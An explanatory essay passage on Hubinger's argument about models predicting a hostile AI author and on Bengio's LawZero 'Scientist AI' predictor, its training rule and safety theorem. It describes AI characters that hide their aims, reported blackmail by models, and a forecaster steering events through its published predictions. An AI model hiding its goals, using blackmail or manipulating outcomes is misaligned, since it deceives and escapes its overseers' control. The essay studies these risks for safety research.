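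Hubinger and colleagues argue that users can trust each step of a model's reasoning only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner. Prompts that call for better reasoning also make the model more likely to predict an AI reasoner. Restricting the model to the ways people divide up a problem would avoid this, but might waste its abilities, because different subtasks are easy for a model than for people.

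Hubinger revisited the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks the 2023 claim about pre-training has largely held up, because models trained only to predict have remained predictors as they have grown. He puts the chance that pre-training alone causes catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. These are personal estimates, and they concern the simplicity argument, not the hostile-author problem.

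In the same post, he applies the hostile-author problem to post-training. A weak model is bad at acting as a superintelligent AI would, so training favours less ambitious characters. He thinks much of the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from characters that resemble AI in fiction and are easy to detect. As models improve, training may instead favour characters based on the model's best guess about real superintelligence, and some of those would hide their aims well. He worries most about extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, which could produce an agent that no longer predicts any character.

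A commenter on Hubinger's post disagreed, arguing that today's models behave more like a multitude of humans than like ruthless optimisers. The commenter expects training on long tasks to make models more goal-directed, but not enough to overcome the good behaviour learned in earlier training and the checks developers can add.

Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, although they are all trained to act as AI systems. This suggests that predicting an AI is not always dangerous at current levels of ability, at least when developers have shaped its character. He now recommends making it as likely as possible that a model will take on a well-defined, trustworthy AI character. This is closer to the 2023 paper's backstop, the premise about friendly AI, than to its main plan of predicting people.

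Developers can test part of the hostile-author problem directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling a model that someone has built an advanced technology, such as machines made of individual molecules, and asking whether people or AI systems built it. They also suggest showing it expert and amateur work and asking who produced each. If the probability of an AI author rises steeply with quality, the developer has reason to ask for less advanced work. A low probability would offer only limited reassurance, because a post-trained model's stated probabilities may not match the ones that shape its text.

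## Can a model be trained to predict without aims of its own?

The plan to have a model predict human work fails if the model predicts the wrong author. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposes a predictor that would estimate whether statements about the world are true, rather than continue documents. Its training would give it no stake in what happens after it answers. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build this system, which he calls Scientist AI.

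Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described an early version, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It had a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check AI agents' proposed actions, and support research on building smarter AI safely. To keep forecasts from influencing events, they suggested having the system predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these may be wrong once people read them.

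In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) focus on the component that makes the predictions, which they call the Predictor. They treat publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can also forecast, and argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

### Separating facts from claims

Before training, an automatic process called contextualisation would rewrite every source. It would record direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. Everything else would become a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Such a record can be true or false even when the words themselves, such as "Hello!", cannot. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called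 the process a "truthification pipeline" and said that even claims in scientific papers count as communication acts.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. If a drug company's press release contains the sentence "The drug is safe," the rewritten record is "The company stated in a press release on 3 March 2026: The drug is safe." Whether the drug is safe remains an open question for the Predictor.

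Suppose also that 60% of drugs of this type are safe, and that companies describe 95% of their safe drugs and 70% of their unsafe drugs as safe. The press release then raises the probability that this one is safe to

0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 67%

A hospital later records blood test results that are four times as likely if the drug is unsafe, which lowers the probability that it is safe to 34%. If liver damage affects 0.5% of patients on a safe drug and 3% on an unsafe one, a patient's forecast risk of liver damage is 0.34 × 0.5% + 0.66 × 3% ≈ 2.2%.

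| Statement | Probability if "The drug is safe" is recorded as a fact | Probability if it is recorded as a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 100% | 34% |
| A patient taking the drug develops liver damage | 0.5% | 2.2% |

A blood test could not change the figures in the middle column, because the data already contains the statement that the drug is safe. Both versions would still predict that the company's next press release will call the drug safe. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to answer only questions about what someone will write. The separate form for facts is meant to let a user ask about the drug itself.

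Ten websites that copied the press release would barely change the 34%, because they would probably have copied it whether or not the drug was safe. False text that an attacker plants online would enter the data only as a claim. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard doesn't protect against an attack on the rewriting process itself.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

On many subjects, such as history and psychology, the data consists almost entirely of claims, so the Predictor would get little practice with facts if it learned only from verified ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Predictor to consider the truth of a claim as one possible cause whenever it learns to explain that claim. For the press release, another cause might be that the company wants to raise its share price. Training favours causes that together make all the records probable, including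 the blood tests.

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes these hidden causes. The Predictor assigns a probability to each and averages over them, as in the 2.2% forecast. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor would assess whether each step holds. The Predictor can also answer directly, which is faster but less reliable. Because the proposed causes are ordinary sentences, people can read them and check whether they support the answer.

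The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the question's context and the whole dataset. The prior favours simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance if the hospital's blood tests were unrepresentative.

### Training without a stake in outcomes

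In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, developers do not reward, penalise or select versions of the Predictor because of what their answers cause after release. This rules out testing several forecasters on live events and keeping the one with the lowest loss, as the company in the earlier example did. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers can also add those effects to a later training dataset, so one Predictor's answers can influence what the next one learns.

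The paper also states this rule formally. If two sets of future outcomes are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats a Predictor. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each turn. The chance that it moves up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the Predictor from steering the number. To bring the number to 10, the Predictor could forecast a 75% chance of "up" when the number is below 10 and a 25% chance when it is above 10.

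Up and down are interchangeable here, so a Predictor that obeys the rule must treat 3 and −3 as mirror images. If it forecasts a 75% chance of "up" at 3, it must forecast a 75% chance of "down" at −3, which moves the number away from 10. The rule doesn't prevent steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

A partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training process rather than to every Predictor it produces. They acknowledge that compliance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They have also not fully worked out how the formal rule relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

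Ordinary code outside the Predictor selects what to publish. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, the code follows a stated rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank-run example, it could publish a forecast of 10% instead of 90%.

The code can also withhold an answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55%. The code then queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees that answer and if the user doesn't. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm, so the code withholds it.

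### The accuracy argument

Every correctly rewritten record is true, because the company did make its claim. The Predictor therefore has a consistent set of observations to explain, and facts often explain them more simply than claims do. If a compound is toxic, that one fact accounts for laboratory measurements, warnings in several languages and patients' complaints. A Predictor that favours simple explanations should learn to represent such facts. With more computing power, its answers should approach the posterior, and confident errors should become rare.

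Bengio and colleagues define such errors relative to a tolerance. At 10%, for instance, the Predictor makes an error if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. In both cases, the two differ by more than 5 percentage points. The proof that these errors become rare is very short because the paper assumes the hardest part, which is that differences of any fixed size become rare on the questions people ask.

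The argument also assumes that:

- the rewriting process works, although the paper specifies its requirements and not a finished method
- the data is informative, nobody has selected it to mislead, and a correct model of the world is among those the system can consider
- the causal laws that produced past events also govern future ones
- facts play a central part in the best explanations of the data
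- statements written as facts keep their ordinary meaning

When an audience member asked Bengio which part might prove hardest, he named the last of these. For example, "the drug is safe" could come to mean "regulators have approved the drug", which would fit most of the records almost as well. Bengio argues that this should not happen but can't rule it out. He suggests testing whether the Predictor interprets such statements as an ordinary language model does.

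### The safety argument

Training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it reaches the posterior. The safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors with similar training loss make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

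0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues use this calculation only to illustrate the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the calculation's result depends heavily on independence. If a single misunderstanding, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had it, then 1% of Predictors would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their case for rarity can fail if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of error.

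Training can also find very rare things if it rewards progress towards them. Bengio estimates that random moves would produce a winning strategy in the board game Go about once in 10^200 attempts, yet programs that learn from winning and losing play it extremely well. Consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no comparable reward for causing harm. Any increase in dangerous Predictors would have to come from an accidental link with something that training does reward. The paper's main theorem is

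chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the upper limit is 100%, so the theorem gives no protection.

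The proof is simple algebra once C exists, and neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them would not show that R is small. The argument therefore identifies what would have to be true for the system to be safe, without yet showing that it is true. It assumes that:

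- the harm requires many coordinated errors
- Predictors that make those errors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common
- no part of the training rewards the consequences of answers
- nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to bring about a particular outcome
- a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would keep the total risk acceptable, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious one

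LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the errors needed to conceal harm also increase the training loss. The claim is plausible for hidden aims but not for every danger, since an accurate answer about a toxin could help a poisoner.

The Predictor's explanations of its data might also include a hostile AI. Under the plan to predict human work, a model that inferred such an AI might write what that AI would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would instead only estimate the probability that the AI exists, and that a high estimate would raise its forecasts of harm. They acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it never expresses in words, a problem they have only partly solved.

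Lu and Bengio's safety argument covers only aims that arise within the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated errors due to limited data or computing power, or agents that use the Predictor as a component. It also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring.

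### Competence, cost and timing

Before the paper came out, Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. One of Wiblin's objections was that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent, since anyone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. Bengio intends to build agents in much this way, but he would also ask the predictor how likely each action is to cause harm.

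An agent may find harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio proposes training one network as both agent and Predictor, and rejecting actions when its estimate of harm is too uncertain. He expects similar mathematical guarantees for these agents, but the 2026 paper doesn't provide them.

Wiblin also asked whether a system that can't experiment would be less capable. He pointed out that language models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and people or a separate agent could then run it.

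Bengio agreed that using a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would roughly double the computing bill, though he thinks a monitor could be smaller because its task is narrower. He doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost much more than training current models, since it can use the same raw text and network designs. But the safety argument requires training from scratch, and matching the most advanced models would cost far more than LawZero can afford. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million and was negotiating with governments for more.

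Wiblin objected that companies may build dangerous agents before Scientist AI is ready. Bengio wants to start with a rough version, made by fine-tuning an existing model, that companies could add to their current monitors. This version would not have the theoretical guarantees. He expects a stronger demonstration to take a year or two of engineering and more computing power.

Wiblin suggested that improving current methods might also be a better use of effort. If simple fixes could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would achieve four times as much as eliminating the remaining 10%. Bengio said that the two approaches are compatible and that relying on only one would be a mistake. His point is a good reason to test Scientist AI, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI will work in time.

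### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* lists one on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test the Predictor.

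Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to train small models (under about 10 billion parameters) from scratch. It also plans to fine-tune more capable existing models and measure whether they become more honest without losing ability.

The paper proposes asking a trained Predictor about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person said, and checking whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. In the drug example, bad blood tests should lower the probability that the drug is safe, but not the probability that the company will call it safe. An ordinary language model might also pass this test, because current models probably have internal representations of what is true, as Bengio agrees. Researchers would therefore need to train a second model on the same text without the rewriting and compare the two.
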